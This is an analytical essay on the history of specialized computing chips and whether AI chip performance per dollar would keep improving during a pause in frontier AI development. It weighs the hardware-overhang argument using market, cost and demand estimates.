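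That can't be the whole explanation. Hennessy and Patterson's figures show CPUs improving 52 percent a year in this period. At that rate, CPUs become 8 times faster in five years but take more than 16 years to become 1,000 times faster, so the chip's lead must have been much smaller in practice. Amdahl's law shows how this can happen. If a program spends 90 percent of its time on work that the chip does 1,000 times faster, and the other 10 percent doesn't speed up at all, the whole program runs only 9.9 times faster. CPUs would erase that lead in five and a half years, which is close to what happened.

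Bell Labs had a similar experience with a chip called ANNA. LeCun (2019), who was part of the group that developed it, gives its peak speed in *Deep Learning Hardware* as 4 billion operations a second. It ran a realistic network of 130,000 connections in about a millisecond. That was only 3 percent of its peak speed, but about 500 times faster than the best workstations. ANNA and a sister chip came close to commercial use in reading postal envelopes and bank cheques, but the developers chose software on digital signal processors, ordinary chips with many other uses. By the late 1990s, the group's neural networks were reading 10 to 20 percent of all cheques in the United States.

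Neural networks had at least one successful application, but it didn't need a dedicated neural-network chip. Hammerstrom says signal processors won because their other uses gave them high production volumes and a stock of existing software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a similar reason for the failure of the neural-network chips, which had too few users without a consumer market to cover the cost of custom silicon and repeated redesigns.

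Buyers also had little use for more speed. Hammerstrom notes that the neural networks of the time did not scale well to very large sizes, so commercial chips were generally fast enough to run them. Modern networks usually improve as they get larger, so their developers keep finding uses for faster chips. This difference matters more than the slowdown of CPUs, because even a slowly improving CPU will eventually be fast enough for a task that never grows.

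### Cell and ClearSpeed

Two later failures are better tests because they happened after CPU progress had slowed. IBM began developing the Cell processor with Sony and Toshiba in 2001, initially for game consoles. It combined one general-purpose core with eight smaller cores for parallel arithmetic. Sony put it in the PlayStation 3, which sold more than 80 million units, so the original Cell had a very large market.

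In 2008 IBM introduced an improved version of the Cell processor for scientific computing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's Roadrunner used 12,960 of these chips and became the first supercomputer to do more than a thousand trillion calculations a second on the standard test. But by late 2009 IBM had cancelled the successor, which would have had 32 of Cell's smaller cores, according to eWeek's *IBM Says Cell Processor Technology Will Continue*.

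CPUs had not caught up with Cell in energy efficiency. Some of Roadrunner's work moved to Cielo, a supercomputer with ordinary CPUs. TOP500's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* lists Cielo at 1.4 thousand trillion calculations a second and almost 4 megawatts, compared with 1.1 thousand trillion and about 2.3 megawatts for Roadrunner. Cielo therefore used roughly a third more power for the same speed, but it was much easier to program. TOP500 attributes Roadrunner's isolation to the difficulty of writing software for Cell and the lack of future versions. Each problem makes the other worse, since few people will rewrite a program for a chip that has no successor.

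Console buyers had paid for the original design, which made the scientific version cheaper to develop. The next scientific chip needed more support from its own users, but there were too few of them. For the PlayStation 4, Sony chose an AMD chip that combined ordinary CPU cores with a GPU, so there was no new console market either.

The British company ClearSpeed built low-power chips for scientific calculations. ClearSpeed's *A next-generation many-core processor* (2008) compared the company's CSX700 with other chips on a two-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in processing images and signals.

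| Chip | Billion operations a second | Power | Billion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearSpeed CSX700 | 20 | 7 W | 2.9 |
| Cell | 38 | 40 W | 0.95 |
| Nvidia Tesla GPU | 50 | 170 W | 0.29 |
| One CPU core | 3 | 25 W | 0.12 |

The last column divides speed by power. ClearSpeed's presentation gives the GPU only 0.07, which doesn't match the speed and power it lists. Even with the GPU's figure corrected, ClearSpeed's chip was about 10 times as efficient as the GPU and 24 times as efficient as the CPU core. According to HPCwire's *ClearSpeed Puts the Pedal to the Metal* (2008), the chip also had better 64-bit performance per watt than GPUs and could correct memory errors, which GPUs of the time could not.

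Few customers bought ClearSpeed's chip. The company lost £10.4 million in 2008 on revenue of £0.5 million, according to Beyond3D's *ClearSpeed scales down dramatically, CEO resigns*. One of its most important customers, the Tokyo Institute of Technology, had installed ClearSpeed boards in its TSUBAME supercomputer. When the institute upgraded TSUBAME in November 2008, it added 170 Nvidia GPU units instead, according to Tokyo Tech News' *Supercharging a supercomputer* (2009).

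Gustafson (2008), ClearSpeed's chief technology officer for high-performance computing, correctly predicted that specialized chips would return, though most of those that did were GPUs. He argued in *The Return of Acceleration Technology* that CPUs had absorbed the work of earlier accelerators when transistors became cheap, but that accelerators were attractive again because heat and space now limited supercomputers.

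Of these cases, ClearSpeed is the clearest example of a chip failing because of small demand rather than fast CPU progress. The chip was much more efficient than its main competitor, but it needed scientific users to cover its costs, while millions of video game players had already paid for most of the competitor's development.

### Chips that gamers paid for

Neural networks benefited from the same subsidy. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, and some had already argued that the networks would need massive parallelism. But CPUs were bad at the large matrix multiplications that the networks required.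 A typical research workstation in the 1990s did about 10 million operations a second, according to LeCun, and training a simple network to read handwriting could take weeks.

Researchers began trying neural networks on GPUs in the early 2000s, and the gain was obvious by 2013. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. In 2013, another team did the same task with a few GPUs. Hooker says there were four, but the team's own paper describes three machines with four GPUs each.

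Before the deep learning boom, neural networks lacked more than fast hardware. ANNA was 500 times faster than a workstation but did not start a boom. LeCun attributes the later revival to better methods, larger datasets and free software as well as cheap GPUs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says that AlexNet, the network whose 2012 contest win started the boom, would not have succeeded without ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware.

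GPUs let researchers show the value of neural networks before there was a market large enough to justify designing a chip for them. LeCun attributes GPUs' success to their wide availability, flexibility and good software, and the dedicated chips of the 1990s had none of these.

Hardware still favors some research ideas over others, because designers now build chips around established neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs because some of their steps don't fit the matrix hardware. She also cites an estimate by Google's Jeff Dean that new hardware is worth building only if it will be used for more than three years. No one can be sure of that for an untested idea, so researchers have to run it on chips designed for competing methods. Today's AI chips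 therefore create part of their own demand by making one family of methods cheaper to study than the others.

### Chips paid for by a patron

Some specialized chips have survived without a market because someone was willing to pay for them. Astronomers at the University of Tokyo began building the GRAPE computers in 1989 to simulate star clusters. Every star pulls on every other, so simulating a cluster of 100,000 stars requires calculating the forces between about 5 billion pairs at each step. A GRAPE chip calculated only these gravitational forces, and an ordinary computer did everything else. GRAPE-6, completed in 2002, cost only a few million dollars and had a peak speed of about 64 trillion operations a second, compared with about 41 trillion for the Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest general-purpose supercomputer.

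Public research grants paid for the machines, but the one-time cost of a custom chip rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars in the early 1990s to millions by the mid-2000s, which made each new generation harder to fund. From about 2007, astronomers found that GPUs, which gamers had paid for, could do the same calculations at a competitive speed, and many switched. ClearSpeed's chips, which also had few users, lost them to GPUs too.

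Anton, designed to simulate how the atoms in proteins move, has lasted longer. It was built by D. E. Shaw Research, a laboratory funded by the hedge-fund founder David Shaw. The simulations advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Each step depends on the one before, so adding computers helps only if they can exchange results extremely quickly. The first Anton, which began running in 2008, was roughly 100 times faster at these simulations than general-purpose supercomputers.

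The laboratory built new versions in 2014 and 2021, moving from 90 to 40 and then to 7 nanometres. It has not published their development costs. It provides a machine for academic researchers in Pittsburgh at no charge, so it does not rely on sales to recover those costs.

Anton shows that the threshold applies only to designers who have to earn their money back, since a rich enough patron can keep a specialized chip improving for over a decade. But Anton's versions came six or seven years apart, while Nvidia released a new data-centre design about every two years. Anton's patron also paid only for the design, not for the factories or the process nodes.

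### Cryptocurrency mining

Demand for mining chips was large but rose and fell sharply. Bitcoin miners compete by repeating one fixed calculation, and the winners receive new bitcoins, so their income depends on bitcoin's price. That price fell from about $19,000 in December 2017 to about $3,200 a year later, and from $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later.

If efficiency gains depended closely on demand, they should have slowed after each crash. The table uses power ratings published by Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines. A terahash is a trillion repetitions of the calculation.

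| Bitmain machine | First shipped | Joules per terahash | Yearly gain in efficiency since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| S9 | mid-2016 | 98 | |
| S15 | late 2018 | 57 | 24% |
| S19 Pro | spring 2020 | 29.5 | 59% |
| S19 XP | summer 2022 | 21.5 | 16% |
| S21 XP | late 2024 | 13.5 | 23% |

Efficiency improved faster after both crashes than just before them, but this doesn't mean that crashes help. A chip takes a year or more to design, so Bitmain could have paid for some of the later gains with money from the earlier boom, and the price recovered within a few years each time. A low price also makes efficiency more valuable to the remaining miners, because the machines that use the most electricity become unprofitable first.

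Most of the improvement probably came from better transistors, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff found for earlier mining chips. Better transistors didn't depend on miners' money, so Bitcoin provides little evidence about what would happen to gains that only one group of buyers pays for.

GPUs, a more flexible kind of chip, lost a market on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining. Ethereum's mining calculation had suited GPUs because it depended heavily on memory speed. Ethereum instead began choosing who adds new transactions from among people who put up coins as a deposit. Miners could switch to smaller currencies, but these were worth far too little to keep all the GPUs profitable.

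Nvidia's gaming revenue, which included many of the cards that miners bought, fell from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in May 2022 to $2.0 billion in the next quarter and $1.6 billion in the one ending in October. Most of the fall came before Ethereum stopped using mining, when cryptocurrency prices were already dropping and shops had too many unsold cards. Nvidia doesn't know exactly how many of its GPUs went to miners, so the size of Ethereum's effect is uncertain. Nvidia still released a new generation of gaming GPUs that October because gamers wanted it. Gamers could also use the GPUs that miners no longer needed, whereas a chip that only mined Ethereum had almost no other use.

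### How today's AI market differs

Sun workstations replaced specialized chips for Lisp programmers, signal processors replaced them in cheque readers, and GPUs replaced them for many supercomputer users and astronomers. Each replacement had many more buyers, though the specialized chip was often better at the task. Specialized chips still face this danger even though CPUs now improve more slowly, and since 2005 the main threat has come from GPUs that a larger group of users has already paid for.

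AI chips are now winning that competition. The Lisp machine market of 1986 was worth about $600 million in today's money. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took in more than that from high-performance computing about every two days. That revenue includes ordinary CPUs, but AI chips alone would still be far ahead of the Lisp machine market.

The market for AI chips is also broader. Symbolics relied on a few thousand specialists, many of them funded by one government programme. AI chips are used to recommend posts, answer questions, write software and train new models, and the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) covers accelerators for small embedded devices as well as data centres. If one of these uses declined, most GPUs could be moved to another. Only the narrowest AI chips, such as those with a single model built in, still have the weakness of the 1990s chips.

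AI chips have many uses, but a handful of companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, place a large share of the orders. Much of what these companies are building is for demand they expect but don't yet have. Symbolics made a similar bet in 1986, when it signed ten-year office leases to accommodate growth that did not happen.

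## Whether AI chip progress would stall without AI demand

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion. Its data-centre division, which mostly sells AI chips and the equipment that connects them, brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93 percent (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Applied to AI, Thompson and Spanuth's argument implies that computing for AI would get cheaper more slowly without these buyers, because few others would pay for AI-specific gains and general-purpose chips improve too slowly to replace AI chips.

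AI chip progress would not stop if AI demand fell, because other buyers would still want better process nodes. Depending on how far demand fell, the smaller AI market might also still be large enough to cover the cost of new designs.

### Hardware overhang

This prediction matters most in the debate over whether governments should pause development of more powerful AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a common objection to a pause. Suppose a worldwide ban stopped all progress in AI capabilities for five years. Chips would keep improving, so when the ban ended, developers could immediately train models with far more computing than before, and capabilities might leap ahead. This unused potential is called a hardware overhang. A sudden leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have less time to study each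 generation of models and society less time to adapt.

If chips for AI hardly improved without AI demand, the overhang would be small and the objection based on it would be much weaker. RobertM makes this case in the August 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for the hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure that developers need to build stronger models. Companies would spend less on chip research and build fewer factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missed work has to be done in sequence, so catching up after a pause could take nearly as long as doing the work without one.

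RobertM also cited the shortage of AI chips at the time as evidence that hardware would still hold developers back after a pause. Commenters drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage, arguing that a pause would give chipmakers time to catch up. RobertM replied that chipmakers had been cautious about expanding even in a boom, so they would probably be more cautious if their largest customers suddenly needed less. Another commenter thought the shortage was more simply explained by physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories and by Nvidia's near-monopoly.

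Since then, chipmakers have responded strongly to demand. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a supplier of the substrates that connect a chip to its circuit board, would expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. This supports RobertM's claim that investment follows expected sales, but it also means a pause today would begin with much more production capacity than one in 2023 would have.

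The commenters' other main objection was that these chips have uses besides AI training. Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games, and people would keep using existing AI models during a pause. Sales outside data centres now make up only 7 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so the point about games is weaker than it was in 2023, but the point about existing models has become stronger.

### The projection of 64 times more computing per dollar

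One commenter predicted that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause. The commenter says Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card is four times better at inference than its predecessor, so three more generations with the same gain would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The projection assumes a new generation every year. The RTX 5090 came out in January 2025, more than two years after the 4090, and at that pace three generations take almost seven years. The projection also equates gains in speed with gains in speed per dollar, although new chips often cost more.

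| Growth in performance per dollar | Gain after three years | Years needed for a 64-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold every year, as the commenter assumed | 64× | 3 |
| Doubling every year, as in the switch to Blackwell | 8× | 6 |
| 49% a year, Epoch AI's average for 2023–2025 | 3.3× | 10 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years, Epoch AI's trend since the early 2010s | 2.3× | 15 |

Even if a pause did not slow chip progress at all, the gain would probably be between two- and fivefold.

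The commenter also predicted that the largest training runs would effectively become 32,000 times larger, with a factor of 64 from hardware, another factor of 64 from better algorithms, and a factor of 8 from bigger budgets. Replacing the hardware factor with 3.3 reduces the total to about 1,700. Nearly all of that comes from algorithms and spending, so someone who accepts those two factors could still expect a large jump after a pause even if chips had stopped improving.

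### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also led to the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. Even then, the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

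A reply in the LessWrong version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* also discusses the US navy between the world wars. Its growth looked somewhat similar, but the navies of the other great powers didn't follow this pattern.

Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces and airlines wanted them. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of that market. AI, however, is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, so AI Impacts expects chips to improve less if governments restrict AI. A reply to AI Impacts argues that computing will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses, and that AI may differ from other technologies because computing limits it.

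AI Impacts also points to nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised costs. Supporters of nuclear power argue that looser rules could cut construction costs to a tenth, their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall immediately to where the old trend would have led by now. This fits RobertM's view that progress depends on continued building, but a nuclear plant has no component that gets much better each year because of other customers.

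Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the overhang argument for other reasons in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AI could improve abruptly at some threshold even without a pause, for instance once a model can design better algorithms and chips. They also point out that after a training run, the chips used to train the model can run many copies of it, so racing ahead also creates an overhang. In their view, faster progress doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers intend.

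They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then set out to build far more computing hardware. That is a reason to doubt his motives but doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. None of their objections depends on how much chips would improve during a pause.

### How much demand would remain

Several policies could be called "a pause," and they would affect chip demand very differently. Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately, so estimates have to start from how AI developers use their chips.

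| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing used by the five largest frontier developers, end of 2025 | Under half |
| Share of a frontier developer's computing that goes to research and training, 2025 | About 50% at OpenAI, 60% at Anthropic |
| Share of that research and training spending that goes to final training runs | 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai, 22.6% at MiniMax |

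The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest of the world's AI chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, generate images and video, or do research in fields such as biology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's roughly even split. The figure for Anthropic follows from Epoch AI's estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

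The last row comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The final training run produces the model a company releases. Before it, the company pays for many smaller experiments, generating training data, and models it never releases. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending when they went public. The OpenAI figure is for 2024.

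A cap on the largest training runs would directly affect only a small share of the world's AI computing. Final runs use about 7 percent of it with the highest figures in the table (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.226), and about 2.4 percent with OpenAI's figures. Developers would probably move the freed chips to smaller models and experiments. One commenter on RobertM's essay thought that a cap might even encourage investment, because weaker companies would have a chance to catch up. Some experiments would lose their purpose if no large run could follow them, but demand for chips would probably fall by only a few percent, if at all.

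Suppose instead that governments banned all work on new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones. If the five largest developers stopped all research and training, that would remove 25 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing. That share may be higher by now, because Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to expand faster than the rest of the industry in 2026. Deloitte estimates that inference makes up two thirds of AI computing, so even a halt to all AI training would remove only a third.

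The remaining customers would still want better AI chips. Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building* (2025) explains that companies are under pressure to make inference cheaper and faster because that is where a model starts to earn money. Designers would probably concentrate on features such as memory speed and give less attention to features that only training needs. The resulting chips could still be useful for training after the pause. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and Denain and Wu note that this process is mostly running the model.

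A collapse of all demand for AI would be far more severe. Nvidia's revenue outside data centres is about $8.2 billion a quarter, 7 percent of the total, and some of that depends on AI. Google's TPUs would have no market. Gamers would still create a little demand for AI hardware, because Nvidia's gaming cards use neural networks to sharpen images. Such a collapse is more likely to come from disappointed customers or investors than from a pause. In that case, cheap chips would create an overhang only if people later wanted to train large models again.

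Governments could also limit the chips themselves. Holden Karnofsky's ideal pause in *We're not ready* would cover investment in building more AI hardware as well as more capable models. One commenter on RobertM's essay preferred to restrict chip factories, because developers could make up for a delay in software more easily than for a five-year delay in a factory. Most of the demand would remain under such limits, but sales would depend on what the rules allowed.

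US restrictions on exports to China give some idea of how buyers and sellers respond. They limited the arithmetic speed of the chips Nvidia could sell there, so Nvidia designed the H20, which was slower at arithmetic than the H100 but had faster memory. In Epoch AI's data, the H20 had only a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but buyers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. The United States then restricted the H20 too, and sales fell to $0.2 billion by the third quarter.

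Some of the demand went elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Huawei made about 6 percent of the world's AI chips that year, using a separate supply chain. Limits adopted by only some countries may therefore slow the chipmakers they cover and give competitors more customers. Worldwide limits would avoid this but be much harder to agree on and enforce.

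### Chips last for years

Chip sales can fall much further than chip use, because companies buy chips to expand their computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Companies therefore bought the equivalent of about 13 million H100s that year. If use then stayed constant and each chip lasted six years, they would have to replace only about 3.3 million a year, and sales would fall by 75 percent.

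Now suppose that demand for AI computing would have tripled again, to 60 million, but a ban on new frontier models removes 30 percent of it:

- Companies need 42 million instead of 60 million.
- They already have 20 million, including the chips that used to train frontier models.
- They buy 22 million instead of 40 million, a reduction of 45 percent.

A 30 percent fall in use thus becomes a 45 percent fall in purchases. But 22 million is still far more than the 13 million companies bought the year before, so chipmakers' sales would keep growing.

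Whether chip progress would stall depends on how fast the use of existing models grows. In 2026 there was little sign of weak demand. Epoch AI reported that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year, and that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. But some of this demand comes from new models that can do more than the old ones, and a ban on such models would remove that source of growth.

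Companies could also serve more users without buying new chips. The research firm Alpine Macro argues that better software can make Nvidia's A100 two to three times faster than it was at release, and that inference often doesn't need the latest hardware because a larger number of older chips can do the same work (Fortune, 2025). Alpine Macro was arguing that old chips keep their value, but the same facts mean that companies running existing models could postpone new purchases.

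The durability of chips also weakens RobertM's argument, because it makes the overhang depend on how many chips companies buy as well as on how much chips improve. If companies bought another 13 million H100-equivalents a year for three years and retired none, the world's total would rise from 20 million to about 60 million, even with no improvement in chips. After the pause, owners could move some of these chips from inference to training, though they would lose revenue from customers.

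### How small the AI market could become

An AI chip that costs $500 million to design and is twice as cost-effective as a GPU has to bring in about $880 million in total sales. One percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue is $1.1 billion a quarter. If AI demand fell by 99 percent, the remaining market could still pay for a new design every year or so, provided one company got most of the sales.

AI chips advanced even when the market was much smaller than it is today. Nvidia introduced its matrix instructions in 2017, when its annual revenue was under $10 billion, about what it now earns in eight days. However, the early steps were probably the easiest, and design costs have risen since, so the same money would buy less progress now.

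Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion, mostly for research, and a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the October 2026 quarter. If AI demand collapsed completely and Nvidia's other products had the same margin as its AI chips, their $8.2 billion of revenue would leave about $6.1 billion for operating expenses. Nvidia would have to cut its spending by a third, but it could still afford the $5.8 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. If the margin on those products were 50 percent, it would have only $4.1 billion.

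Without AI demand, Nvidia would still have a large research budget, but it would spend most of it on improving chips for gamers, carmakers and designers. Some of those improvements, such as better memory and faster 32-bit arithmetic, would also help AI.

### A five-year comparison

At Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year, a dollar buys 7.3 times as much computing after five years (1.49⁵). If all design improvements stopped, only the manufacturing process would get better. Dally credits manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain over ten years, or about 1.6-fold over five (√2.5). At that rate, a 7.3-fold gain would take about 22 years.

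Other reasonable assumptions give different results.

| Assumption | Growth rate | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI demand continues, trend since 2023 | 49% a year | 7.3× |
| The same, across the 90 percent confidence interval | 36–66% a year | 4.7–12.6× |
| AI demand continues, trend since the early 2010s | Doubling every 2.5 years | 4.0× |
| Process gains only, Dally's estimate | 2.5× a decade | 1.6× |
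| Process gains only, counting all the extra transistors | 11× a decade | 3.3× |

With the assumptions least favourable to the argument, the gap almost disappears, from 4.0 to 3.3.

The main comparison also mixes growth in performance per dollar (the 49 percent) with performance per watt (Dally's 2.5). Counting all the extra transistors on a chip would overcorrect, because transistors have not become cheaper as fast as their number has grown.

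The 7.3-fold figure is also uncertain, because the 49 percent comes from only three years of data and leaves out most of the gain from shorter number formats. If AI chips are running out of easy improvements, progress could slow over the next five years even if demand stays high.

The 1.6-fold figure could be too high, because AI buyers now provide most of the growth in the revenue that helps TSMC pay for new process nodes, and the process might improve more slowly without them. It could also be too low, because it includes no design improvements, and other customers would still pay for some. For comparison, the rough estimate of 23 percent a year, based on Intel's prices for 2009–2013, implies a 2.8-fold gain for CPUs over five years without any AI demand.

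The figure of 1.6 is much too low for a policy that leaves most AI demand in place. A cap on the largest training runs would leave progress close to the continuing trend, and a ban on new frontier models would probably slow it only moderately.

### Chips already under development

Progress would not drop to the lower rate as soon as demand fell. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia has planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028, and that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. The new capacity at Kinsus won't be fully available until the third quarter of 2028. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than four times its revenue for the quarter. TSMC has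 already spent years on the process nodes it will introduce in 2028.

Suppose that AI demand disappeared completely but chips already under development kept performance per dollar growing at 49 percent for two more years. After that, only the process improves:

| | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI demand continues | 3.3× | 7.3× |
| AI demand ends, with a two-year lag | 2.4× | 2.9× |
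| AI demand ends, with no lag | 1.3× | 1.6× |

Given the lag, a three-year pause would reduce progress by only about a quarter, even in the extreme case of no AI demand. A longer pause would reduce it much more. One commenter on RobertM's essay similarly argued that existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research by a few years.

Two years may be too long an estimate if demand collapses completely. A company will cancel a chip if sales won't cover the remaining costs, however much it has already spent on the design. IBM did this with the successor to its Cell processor. Companies are much more likely to finish their designs if inference customers are still waiting for the chips.

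Engineers would also still know how to build matrix units and use 4-bit numbers, and after a pause they could put an existing design on a newer process node. But they would need time to make the improvements that nobody had worked on during the pause. OpenAI's first chip took about 16 months from the first hiring to the finished design, and manufacturing takes several more months. If experienced engineers had moved to other fields, as AI Impacts expects in a long ban, rebuilding the teams would add to the delay.

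### Cheaper chips without technical progress

A fall in demand could also lower prices. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so it spends about 25 cents to produce each dollar's worth of chips. If competition for the remaining buyers cut its margin to 50 percent, prices would fall by half, and a dollar would buy twice as much computing without any improvement in the chips. With five years of process gains as well, computing per dollar would rise 3.1-fold instead of 1.6-fold. If Nvidia sold its chips at cost, the increase would be 6.3-fold, close to the 7.3-fold gain with continued AI demand.

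Nvidia's costs include the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, which are also high now and could shrink. Failing companies might sell their used chips for even less.

The price of renting the same chip can change substantially. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the hourly price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. GPU rental prices then rose by about 30 percent in 2026, when demand from AI companies exceeded supply.

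A price cut is a one-time gain, whereas technical progress adds up year after year. Lower profits would also leave less money for research. If developers all wanted chips again when a pause ended, prices would rise just when the overhang was expected to appear. Only people who had bought chips during the pause would keep the full benefit of the lower prices.

### Expectations about the end of a pause

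Chipmakers invest for the demand they expect several years ahead, so a pause would affect them less if they expected it to end soon. A chip that a company began designing at the start of a three-year pause might reach customers only shortly before the pause ended, so chipmakers would have little reason to stop designing if everyone knew the end date.

Even an uncertain return could justify a lot of research. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in the October 2026 quarter. A 10 percent chance of earning that much in one quarter after a pause would be worth $7.8 billion, more than 15 times the $500 million cost of designing an AI chip. A real company would value the chance at less, because the profit would be years away and competitors would pursue it too. Still, investors would probably have to be very pessimistic before AI chip design stopped completely.

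AI Impacts gives reasons for such pessimism. The political coalition that wins a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors who expected similarly lasting restrictions on AI might move their money elsewhere, and students might choose other careers.

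Expectations also affect when developers buy chips. If chips keep improving, a developer that only wants them for training after the pause has a reason to wait until just before the pause ends to buy them. A known end date would probably sustain research during the pause and bring a rush of orders and higher prices near the end. An open-ended ban would give developers less reason to stockpile chips and chipmakers less reason to improve them, so it would probably leave a smaller overhang than a fixed pause of the same length.
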